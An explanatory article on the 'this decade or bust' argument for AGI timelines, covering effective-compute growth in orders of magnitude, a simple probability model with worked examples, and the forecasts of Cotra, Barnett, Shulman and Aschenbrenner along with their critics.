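# The argument that AGI comes by about 2030 or much later: its versions and proponents

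## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

The "this decade or bust" argument holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will most probably arrive while the computing power and research effort behind AI are still growing several-fold a year. Its proponents say that this growth must slow around 2030, and that if AGI has not come by then, it may take much longer. The name comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who used the phrase in an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

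AGI means AI that does almost all cognitive tasks (such as writing, programming and analysing data) at least as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, has nearly the same definition in its glossary. Some other definitions differ slightly. For example, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines AGI as AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Forecasters who use a stricter definition will tend to predict later dates from the same evidence.

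### Compute, algorithms and orders of magnitude

An AI model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by feeding in examples, comparing its predictions with the right answers, and adjusting the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better, repeating this across trillions of pieces of data. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2019 and its successor GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ a year later, according to estimates that Situational Awareness takes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

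Figures with more than twenty zeros are awkward to compare, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of a little over three. Training compute rose about 75-fold, or nearly two OOMs, from GPT-2 to GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures to November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year.

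Models improve through algorithmic progress as well as more compute. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both how much less compute later models need to match an earlier one and how much more capable models become on an unchanged compute budget. The first measure is easier to use in forecasting because it expresses a better method as a multiplier on compute. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute, a developer who keeps the old budget is in effect training with ten times as much.

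Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines growth in effective compute as the increase in raw computation that would give the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. 80,000 Hours uses figures of fourfold yearly growth in training compute and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. In OOMs the two rates are added, so about 0.6 plus 0.5 gives 1.1 OOMs a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a rounder estimate of tenfold, or one OOM, a year and cautions that the uncertainties in the separate factors compound.

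Using a single multiplier for algorithmic progress is a simplification, and perhaps a serious one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the size of the algorithmic gain depended on how much compute the model used. For a model trained with only about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations in the study together gave a gain of about 7.9-fold over the LSTM, an older type of network, which is far short of earlier estimates. At the compute levels of 2023, the move from the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. So the figure of half an OOM a year from algorithms is an average over a few jumps and long periods of little progress. It may also depend on compute continuing to grow, since some methods help mainly at large scale.

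### From compute to a date

The argument starts from the claim that capability rises with effective compute. The evidence is a set of regularities called scaling laws. When developers increase training compute tenfold, performance on many kinds of task tends to improve by a predictable amount. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. It could still fail at scales nobody has tried. Scaling laws also concern technical scores, which do not always reflect how useful a model is. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model's technical gains were in line with scaling laws.

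None of this establishes how much effective compute AGI needs. One common yardstick is the human brain, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes in a review of forecasting methods that estimates of the brain's compute vary by orders of magnitude. The step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is also an undemonstrated assumption. The researcher Carl Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that AGI probably needs more compute than one minute of a fruit fly's existence would involve, and that it would be very surprising if it needed as much as a brute-force rerun of evolution. Someone with no better information might spread the probability equally across the many OOMs between these extremes.

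The argument's force comes from spreading the uncertainty over OOMs rather than years. We don't know how many more OOMs AGI will take, so the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how many OOMs are added that year. A forecaster who treats every coming year as equally likely to bring AGI ignores this rate.

AI is now advancing by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year. Situational Awareness estimates that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade even in its best years. AI makes the same gain in a year or a year and a half.

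Simple arithmetic shows that this growth can't last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts a frontier training run at roughly $500 million in computing resources, and at that pace a single run would cost more than the world's present annual output in about ten years. The supply of chips is also a limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while training compute is growing fivefold. If both rates held and runs got no longer, the largest run's share of the world's supply would double every year, and a share that began at 1% would reach 100% in under seven years. Companies face the same limit. Epoch AI points out that the top AI developers have increased their compute faster than the world has, and that once they hold a much larger share, their growth will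 depend more directly on total production.

This kind of arithmetic implies that growth must eventually slow, but not when. The estimate of "around 2030" depends on particular constraints, such as chip factories, power plants and investors' willingness to pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that exponential growth in compute, data and algorithmic techniques is technically feasible until about 2030, and notes that experts disagree about how long the algorithmic gains can continue after that. Those gains depend partly on compute, because researchers need it for their experiments. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete.

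### The formula and two invented examples

Measure effective compute in OOMs above some starting level. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that AGI needs at most $x$ OOMs, and let $C(t)$ be the level that developers have reached at time $t$. AGI has arrived by time $t$ if its requirement is no higher than $C(t)$, so

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = F(C(t)).$$

The yearly probability, meaning the chance that AGI arrives in a given year as opposed to by that year, is the amount this rises over the year. That is roughly

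$$f(C(t)) \times C'(t),$$

where $f$ is the probability density, or how much probability sits on each OOM around the current level, and $C'(t)$ is the growth rate in OOMs per year. The density holds a forecaster's beliefs about how hard AGI is. The growth rate is the speed of the car.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold lies somewhere in the next 12 OOMs and that every OOM is equally likely. Effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year for six years and by 0.3 a year after that. Each of the first six years then has 1.2/12, or 10%, of the probability, for a total of 60%. Each later year has 0.3/12, or 2.5%, and the remaining 4.8 OOMs take 16 years. If the probability were spread evenly over the same 22 years, each year would have about 4.5%.

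If the range widens to 20 OOMs and the growth rates stay the same, each of the six fast years adds 6 percentage points to the chance of AGI, for a total of 36%, and each slow year adds 1.5 points. The chance reaches 50% at the tenth OOM. Fast growth covers 7.2 of those ten OOMs, and the other 2.8 take more than nine years at the slow pace, so it takes about 15 years in all to reach 50%.

Suppose both examples start in January 2024. In each, the modal year, meaning the most likely year of arrival, falls before 2030 (the six fast years tie because the probability is spread evenly across them). The median year, by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, is 2028 in the first example and 2039 in the second. Two forecasters can therefore agree that each fast year is more likely than any later year and still differ by a decade on when AGI becomes more likely than not. Reading "most likely before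 2030" as "probably before 2030" confuses the mode with the median.

The results in these examples depend on the flat spread. Growth falls by a factor of four, so the yearly probability also falls unless the density is more than four times higher on the OOMs after the slowdown. A forecaster convinced that AGI needs at least eight more OOMs would assign no probability to the fast years, and the peak would come in the slow ones. One who thinks current systems are nearly there would concentrate probability on the next two or three OOMs and get a sharper, earlier peak than in either example. AGI may also depend on something that money, chips and extra researchers do little to speed up, such as a rare conceptual insight. In that case $C(t)$ measures the wrong thing, and its fast growth is little help in predicting the date.

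### What "bust" means, and the usual exception

The claim is fairly mild, despite the word "bust". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who used the slogan in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), immediately qualified it as "more like lower marginal probability per year". In the 12-OOM example, 40% of the probability still lies beyond the sixth year, and in the 20-OOM example 64% does. Effective compute keeps rising throughout. The examples use a sudden change of speed for simplicity, but 80,000 Hours expects progress to slow gradually.

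The percentages above are chances as seen from the start. If six fast years pass without AGI, a forecaster has to rule out the OOMs already covered and rescale the chances for the rest. In the 12-OOM example, the chance of AGI in the seventh year is then 0.3/4.8, or about 6%, down from 20% for the sixth year, when six OOMs were left and growth was still fast. Even odds are then another eight years away. In the 20-OOM example, the yearly chance drops from almost 9% to a little over 2%, and even odds are about 21 years away. AGI "may take much longer" in this sense, and the wait depends heavily on how wide the range was to begin with.

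Most proponents make one large exception, for automated AI research. Algorithmic progress slows partly because the number of researchers can't keep multiplying. If AI does their work, research effort can keep growing, and $C'(t)$ need not fall. AI could become good enough for this at a lower level of effective compute than AGI requires, so the fast years would only have to reach that lower level. In the 12-OOM example, growth that stayed at 1.2 OOMs a year would cover the remaining range in four years instead of 16.

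How much automated research could achieve with a limited supply of chips is disputed. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, a shortage of compute will soon limit what extra researchers, human or AI, can add. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes this dependence, which rules out a runaway acceleration from software alone, but acknowledges that the assumption is contestable. Forecasters also disagreed in a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They estimated the probability that, at some point in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Both estimates predate the advances of 2026.

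## Forerunners, 2020 to 2023: forecasts counted in compute instead of years

Forecasters were using compute to predict when AGI would arrive long before 2024. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a history of the method. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the number of operations per second in computers and in the human brain, and predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made the same comparison in about 2000, and both predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

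Deep learning then sped up the growth in compute. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) discussed an OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months, and asked what would follow if that growth continued. By mid-2023 most parts of the "this decade or bust" argument had been published, but not the claim that 2030 is the turning point.

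### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned the comparison with the brain into a full probability model of when someone could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI). *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers published on Cold Takes, describes TAI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Unlike AGI, TAI is therefore defined by its effects on the world rather than by its skills.

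One half of the model, the $F$ in the previous section's formula, is a probability distribution over the compute needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra built it from six "anchors", which are comparisons with computation in nature. The lowest is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. The highest, at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is the computation in the brains of all animals over evolutionary history. The anchors in between are estimates for training a network about as capable as the brain, with variants for tasks that last seconds, hours or years. Longer tasks take more compute because the model has to work through a whole task before it gets any feedback. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

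The resulting distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praises the report but doubts that its arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* makes the question more concrete by asking what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute, and how likely it is that some form of TAI would result. The answer is a belief about $F$ alone and involves no dates.

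The other half of the model uses spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to forecast how much compute developers can afford. Its spreadsheet starts with a $1 billion training run in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until a single run costs 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms increase effective compute by about 30% a year. Together, these trends make effective compute grow about 2.4-fold a year.

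Cotra's model already had spending scale up until it reached a ceiling of 1% of US GDP. That was about $230 billion, eight doublings from $1 billion, so spending would level off shortly after 2040 and then grow with the economy, at 2 or 3% a year. The slowdown is mild, because cheaper chips and better algorithms would still raise effective compute by more than 1.7-fold a year.

Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the results were a chance of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. That averages just under one percentage point a year for the first 16 years and 2.5 points a year for the next 14. The yearly probability therefore rises after the mid-2030s, whereas under "this decade or bust" it would fall.

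### Barnett's framework of May 2023

Matthew Barnett used nearly the same method in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, but his forecast had a very different shape. His model has four parameters: the training compute that TAI requires, and the growth rates of spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress. Spending again stops rising once it reaches some share of world output.

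Barnett estimated the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. His "Direct Approach" assumes that if nobody can tell an AI's mathematics papers from those of mathematicians, the AI is at least as competent as the mathematicians. He used scaling laws to estimate how much text a judge would need to tell a model's output from human writing, and how that amount grows with training compute. He concluded that a model trained with 2022 algorithms would probably need less than about 10³⁵ FLOP to be roughly indistinguishable from a human over texts longer than the average scientific manuscript. He treated this as a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to reach TAI with less compute than imitating people requires. His own distribution centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

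Situational Awareness estimates that GPT-4, which came out that year, took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That left about 6.4 to 7.1 orders of magnitude to reach 10³² FLOP. Developers would get there around 2040 at the 2.4-fold yearly growth in Cotra's model, or around 2030 at one order of magnitude a year.

Barnett's dates were later than this because his milestone was harder and he allowed for delays. He defined TAI as arriving in the first year when world output or energy consumption exceeds its previous peak by 30%, or when fewer than a billion biological humans remain alive, so a highly capable model that nobody had yet put to work would not count. He gave TAI only about a 1% chance of arriving within four years. He calculated that even if software as efficient as the human brain appeared overnight, the world's AI hardware could run only about ten million human-equivalent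 workers. Adding hardware would be slow, since a new chip factory takes about three years to build. He expected TAI within 15 years if nothing held it back, but his median year was 2045 after including regulation and other delays.

His modal year was 2029. The article lists his cumulative probabilities, and subtracting each from the next gives the chance for each period:

| Period | Chance that TAI arrives in the period | Average per year |
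|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 18% | |
| 2030–2034 | 16% | 3.2 points |
| 2035–2039 | 9% | 1.8 points |
| 2040–2044 | 7% | 1.4 points |
| 2045–2049 | 4% | 0.8 points |
| 2050–2099 | 24% | 0.5 points |

Nearly all of the first 18% of the probability lies between mid-2027 and the end of 2029, at six or seven percentage points a year. The yearly chance then halves in the early 2030s and keeps falling. It also falls for someone who updates on TAI not having arrived yet. That person would put the chance of TAI arriving in the next five years at about 20% in 2030 and 8% in 2045.

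This curve has the shape that the later argument describes, and it appeared a year before Aschenbrenner published that argument. Barnett's stated purpose was to justify a 47% chance of TAI before 2043, and he drew attention to the gap between mode and median. He didn't present the curve as a case for TAI this decade. The high peak was partly a correction. According to a note in the article, he changed the distribution after criticism because the earlier plot gave an unrealistically low chance to the years before 2030.

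Aschenbrenner ends his addendum in Situational Awareness by crediting Barnett with "a nice related visualization" that considers "just compute and biological bounds". That description fits a simpler chart than the one in the 2023 article, whose curve also reflects algorithmic progress and delays. A chart of only compute and biological bounds would show how quickly compute is moving through the range between a low and a high biological estimate.

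### Shulman on a scale-up that happens once

Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview from June 2023, contains almost all of the reasoning. Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, noted that compute in machine learning had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little more than half of that growth took place in the 58 years to 2010, and the rest in the 13 years since. Because developers were running through the amounts of compute that AGI might require about four times as fast as before, he said, this was a period with "a very elevated chance of AI per year".

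In the 2000s, Shulman would have spread his probability fairly evenly over possible compute requirements for AGI, such as 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations. By 2023 he expected the scale-up in compute to cover about half of the remaining range "over the next 10 years or so". Someone with an even spread must then put about half of their probability on those years, assuming people ever build AGI. Shulman thought recent progress in language models supported this estimate.

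Patel asked how the growth could continue, given that GPT-4 had already cost $50 million or $100 million and four more orders of magnitude would cost trillions. Shulman answered that large technology companies had research budgets of tens of billions of dollars a year, so a $100 billion project was within reach if they spread it over several years and each larger model kept opening up new uses. Existing factories could also make over ten times as many AI chips by switching from other products, he said, because as of 2021 Nvidia had accounted for less than 10% of the revenue of TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, and much of that was for gaming. A trillion-dollar run would need new factories, which take a long time to build, although very high revenue from AI could speed up construction.

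He then described how progress could stall. Companies could reach the $100 billion run without getting AGI, and software progress could slow because the AI field had already recruited the physicists and computer scientists it could from other fields. After that, growth would depend on "the slow grind of things like general economic growth, population growth". Shulman concluded that his probability of AGI was relatively concentrated in the next ten years, compared with the rest of the century, because this rapid redirection of resources is "a one-time thing".

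Patel restated this more starkly. He said that if the scale-up failed, the resources for AI would grow with the economy, by about 2% a year, and it would be decades before anyone could train a $10 trillion model by brute force. Shulman gave no figure for how long the slow period would last. He thought the inputs in the scale-up would probably be enough to produce AI that could accelerate its own development, so he considered a stall the less likely outcome.

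### A ceiling, but no date

None of these three authors made 2030 a dividing line. Cotra's spending ceiling takes effect after 2040, and in Barnett's list 2030 is only the first of several years. Shulman gave ten years, to about 2033, as a rough length for the scale-up. All three expected a limit on spending, but none worked out in these texts when power supply or chip production would end the fast growth.

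Spending estimates from the time also pointed to a later date. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* started from a largest run of $380 million in 2025 and assumed growth of 0.2 OOMs a year. On that path, the cost would pass $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. Costs have risen much faster. With the $500 million run and 3.5-fold yearly growth mentioned in the previous section, the cost would reach $233 billion in about five years. Training runs would then hit the spending limit in the early 2030s instead of around 2040, where forecasters had placed it, even if the amount a country or company would pay stayed the same.

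### What biological anchors got wrong

Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040 by 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked why a model with such good premises had given a date that now looked about twenty years too late. He attributed the error to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed gains of about 30% a year, but the measured figure was about 200%, a tripling each year.

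Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of six image-recognition models. They found that the best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, to match its performance. The compute requirement had halved every 16 months, a gain of nearly 70% a year. Cotra lowered the rate because progress on a narrow benchmark might overstate progress towards TAI, and she warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. According to Alexander, later research suggests the reverse, because gains look slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, than at the frontier.

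Cotra's largest error was her estimate of algorithmic progress, but it was probably not the only important one. Alexander thinks she was close on spending and chip prices, and notes that she left out the growing length of training runs. Her parameters for 2025 onwards imply that physical compute grows 1.9-fold a year, while Alexander uses Epoch AI's figure of 3.6-fold. On these figures, algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Correcting the algorithmic estimate alone would nearly double the model's pace.

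Alexander also reports that the corrected figures give AGI in 2030. That result comes from a later model by Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. John Crox updated the model in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), raising growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year. But Crox also used new estimates of how much research AI could already automate, so the date doesn't result from faster compute growth alone. His central scenario put full automation of the economy in 2027 or 2028, and his conservative one put it in 2035.

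Some of this was foreseeable. Marius Hobbhahn argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and thought TAI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. He also objected that the model used single fixed values for chip prices and algorithmic progress. Its estimates of the compute required ranged over 20 orders of magnitude, but it included little uncertainty about the speed of progress. As a result, Alexander notes, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

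In the Astral Codex Ten comments, one reader suggested that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that she would have adjusted something else if the algorithmic figure had been right. Alexander thought this unlikely because she had so little data to choose from. The reader replied that Cotra had found about five other ways to shorten the forecast in her 2022 update, so the model could have produced an earlier date.

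A more serious dispute concerns the anchors themselves. Alexander thinks they held up, but this is more an impression than a test, based on how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute needed for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays a related criticism from David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He objects that one can learn almost nothing about the algorithms of 2020 from those comparisons, which would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If he is right, the better data on growth since 2020 show how fast developers are gaining orders of magnitude,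 but don't make the estimate of how many they need any firmer.

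## Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024: "this decade or bust" and the trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes his version of the argument in a short addendum to the first chapter of Situational Awareness, the 165-page series he published in June 2024. He estimates how quickly developers are adding orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute and explains why they will add them more slowly after the early 2030s. He doesn't estimate how much compute AGI needs, which is the step that critics of biological anchors attack, and leaves readers to make their own guess.

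### Uncertainty over OOMs, not years

Aschenbrenner used to be more sceptical of early dates for AGI. Putting so much probability on one decade seemed to him like the classic fallacy of thinking one's own time is special. He changed his mind when he concluded that uncertainty about what AGI requires should be spread over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, not over years.

Aschenbrenner expects growth of about five orders of magnitude (OOMs) in four years and more than ten over the decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade from Moore's law in its heyday. A forecaster who thinks each OOM is equally likely to produce AGI must give this decade as much probability as roughly 70 to 100 years of growth at the pace of Moore's law. The decade is unusual because growth is so fast, which anyone can check against data on spending and chips.

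Aschenbrenner gets the five OOMs in the chapter's main text by extrapolating from the jump between GPT-2 and GPT-4. By his count, raw training compute grew by 3.5 to 4 OOMs over that period, and better algorithms added one or two more. For the four years to the end of 2027, he expects another two or three from compute and one to three from algorithms, with a best guess of about five in total, a factor of 100,000. His own trend lines, at half an OOM a year each for compute and algorithms, give only four. Reaching five would require something better than the trend, such as a training cluster costing $100 billion or more by the end of 2027, which he calls only "plausible".

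### Three gains that can happen only once

Spending is the simplest of the three. A million dollars was once an outrageous sum to spend on one model. Aschenbrenner expects training clusters (sets of connected AI chips) to cost $100 billion or $1 trillion by the end of the decade. He regards that as roughly the limit of what big companies can afford and what is feasible as a share of GDP. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, about 2% a year in real terms, and a tenfold increase would take 116 years.

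AI chips have also improved faster than Moore's law, because designers have specialised them. Developers moved from general-purpose processors to graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers then adapted to the transformer. Chips also switched to less precise numbers, from the 64-bit format of traditional supercomputers to 8-bit on Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when Aschenbrenner was writing. None of these steps can be repeated for long, and he expects fully specialised chips by about 2030, with little improvement beyond Moore's law after that.

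The third case is algorithms. Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to spend tens of billions of dollars on research and "all the smartest people in the world" to work on it, so they will find most of the easy improvements. He doesn't expect a hard limit, but he thinks progress must at least slow once most of the scientific talent is in the field, as Shulman had also argued. He calls algorithmic progress the most uncertain of the three, and the source of most of his uncertainty about the 2030s.

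That admission matters because the spending ceiling, the most concrete part of the argument, doesn't produce the bust alone. Algorithmic progress has to fall sharply too. On his figures, spending would add less than 0.1 OOMs in the 2030s and chips 1 to 1.5. If algorithms kept adding half an OOM a year, the total would still be more than six OOMs for the decade, compared with ten in the 2020s. This would be a slowdown, but hardly the drop to a pace "multiples slower" that he predicts. For the pace to fall to a third, algorithms would have to add only about two OOMs in the whole decade. Algorithmic progress might well fall sharply if it depends on growing budgets and staff, but not if AI takes over the research.

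### 2027, the late 2020s and the early 2030s

Aschenbrenner gives several dates in the series and makes a different claim about each. The earliest and best known claim is that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". Later in the same chapter he writes, more boldly, that "we are on course for AGI by 2027". He gives no probability for either statement and adds that the error bars are large.

Aschenbrenner's case for 2027 depends on "unhobbling" as well as effective compute. Unhobbling is his word for removing the limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason step by step or giving it a web browser. The models of early 2024 could think coherently for a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which he compares to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. In an experiment with the board game Hex, 1.2 orders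 of magnitude (OOMs) more compute during play could replace one OOM of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, he reasons, four more OOMs of compute for thinking might be worth three OOMs of training compute, very roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

In the addendum he makes a weaker claim about a later date, that the modal year for AGI should be "later this decade or so" given how fast AI is moving through the OOMs. He leaves the median open because people can reasonably disagree about how hard AGI is to achieve.

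The "slow slog" begins only after the early 2030s. Aschenbrenner writes that if the scale-up doesn't produce AGI "in the next 5-10 years", it might be a long way out. Counted from mid-2024, that window closes between 2029 and 2034, so the slogan "this decade" is stricter than the text. The absence of AGI by the end of 2027 wouldn't contradict the addendum. It would count against the addendum if effective compute were still growing tenfold a year in the late 2030s, with people still doing the research.

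Aschenbrenner predicts superintelligence by the end of the decade in the introduction to the series, which is his most ambitious date. AGI would have to arrive first and then speed up AI research, so someone can accept the addendum without accepting this prediction.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

A later chapter, "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", gives the detail behind the claim about spending. In it, Aschenbrenner (2024) projects what the largest training clusters would look like if training compute kept growing by half an order of magnitude a year. He also projects total investment in AI, assuming it roughly doubles every year. He calls both projections back-of-the-envelope calculations.

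| Year | Cost of the largest cluster | Power it needs | World AI investment that year | Power for all AI, as a share of US electricity production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $500 million | 10 megawatts | | |
| 2024 | billions | 100 megawatts | about $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | about $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | about $2 trillion | 20% |
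| 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | about $8 trillion | 100% |

The 2022 row describes the cluster that trained GPT-4. The costs are for building a cluster, and are much higher than the cost of one training run because a run uses the machines for only a few months. The 2030 cluster would use more than 20% of US electricity production by itself. The last column uses US production only as a point of comparison, since not all of the data centres would be in the United States.

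Aschenbrenner thinks it "pretty likely" that AGI will need a cluster of about $100 billion or less. The trillion-dollar cluster would be for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turns out to be harder than he expects. His best guess therefore leaves about one more tenfold increase in spending as a margin for error.

He expects revenue to pay for the early steps. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate had reportedly doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Doubling every six months would take it to about $10 billion by early 2025, and the same pace would take the yearly AI revenue of a company such as Google or Microsoft to $100 billion by mid-2026. His example is Microsoft Office, which has about 350 million paying subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would collect about $140 billion a year, and the add-on would justify its price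 by saving an average worker a few hours a month. He expects investment to stay ahead of revenue throughout, because companies commit to the next tenfold increase as soon as the last one seems to be paying off.

Beyond $100 billion a year, he has no product to cite and relies on AI approaching AGI. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and an AI that replaced even a fraction of them would earn enough to pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. If the money still fell short, a government might step in for national security reasons. Spending and capability therefore depend on each other. If models stop improving noticeably at the $50 billion stage, investors have little reason to pay for the $500 billion stage, and the fast growth in spending ends years before GDP would limit it.

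Aschenbrenner cites earlier building booms as precedents. Investment of $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of US GDP, while the Manhattan and Apollo programmes peaked at 0.4%. But British railway investment in the 1840s totalled about 40% of a year's GDP, equivalent to some $11 trillion in the United States today, and telecoms companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001. The comparison shows that economies can divert this much money, but many investors lost heavily when the railway and telecoms booms ended.

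Aschenbrenner expected power to be a tighter constraint than money, at least for training clusters. He expected chips to be a noticeably smaller problem than power, and thought natural gas could meet the power demand in the United States if regulators allowed it.

### Charts, high-schoolers and definitions

The chapter's best-known chart plots effective compute on the left axis and human ability on the right. It places GPT-2 level with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary schooler and GPT-4 with a smart high-schooler. A day after the chart appeared, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *AGI by 2027?* (2024) that the human-ability axis "presupposes its own conclusion" and that its relation to the compute axis is arbitrary. He also denied that GPT-4 was equivalent to a smart high-schooler, since it did some things better, others worse and very few reliably.

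Marcus is right about the axis. Researchers can roughly estimate effective compute, but nobody has measured the distance from a high-schooler to an AI researcher in the same units. The next five orders of magnitude could bring a bigger change than the last five, or a much smaller one.

Aschenbrenner had anticipated some of this. He concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed" but still finds it informative. He argues that GPT-4's failures are mostly hobbling, meaning that the raw intelligence is largely there and better training and tools will bring it out. But if every failure counts as hobbling, then no failure can be evidence against the high-schooler label, which is the starting point for the extrapolation.

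Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI also varies. He describes it in one place as models "as smart as PhDs or experts" that can work beside people, in another as AI that can automate basically all jobs that people could do remotely, and in a third as a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. An AI could meet the third description and still fail at much ordinary office work. Aschenbrenner argues that the third is enough because automated researchers would quickly remove the remaining obstacles. He may be right, but "AGI by 2027" is then a forecast about automated AI research, and wider automation depends on a further argument about how fast that research would go.

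Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that the forecast depends on several leaps of faith: that GPT-4 matches a bright high-schooler, that models can reason, that data won't run out and that researchers will fix hallucinations, the convincing false statements that models produce. Kannegieter's evidence on reasoning included the ARC puzzles, which test abstract reasoning on unfamiliar patterns. The best AI score in July 2024 was 43%, while humans averaged 84%. Those scores are now out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

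Aschenbrenner took the point about data more seriously than the others. Meta's Llama 3 had already been trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, held about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. He saw "a very real chance things stall out". He guessed that companies would get round the problem, partly because insiders were optimistic. Kannegieter fairly called this faith that a solution would turn up, though Aschenbrenner did name the approaches he had in mind, including synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback.

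His more specific predictions have done well so far. He expected models to master GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, within "the next generation or two". At the time, the best model scored about 60% and experts in the relevant fields scored about 80%. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026, GPT-5 had scored 88.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.3%. Dubach also credits him with identifying electric power as the main constraint before that view became common in the industry.

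However, high test scores don't amount to the remote worker he described. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, said in the 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that he thought models were still far from fully automating a white-collar job. Aschenbrenner's date is still a year away.

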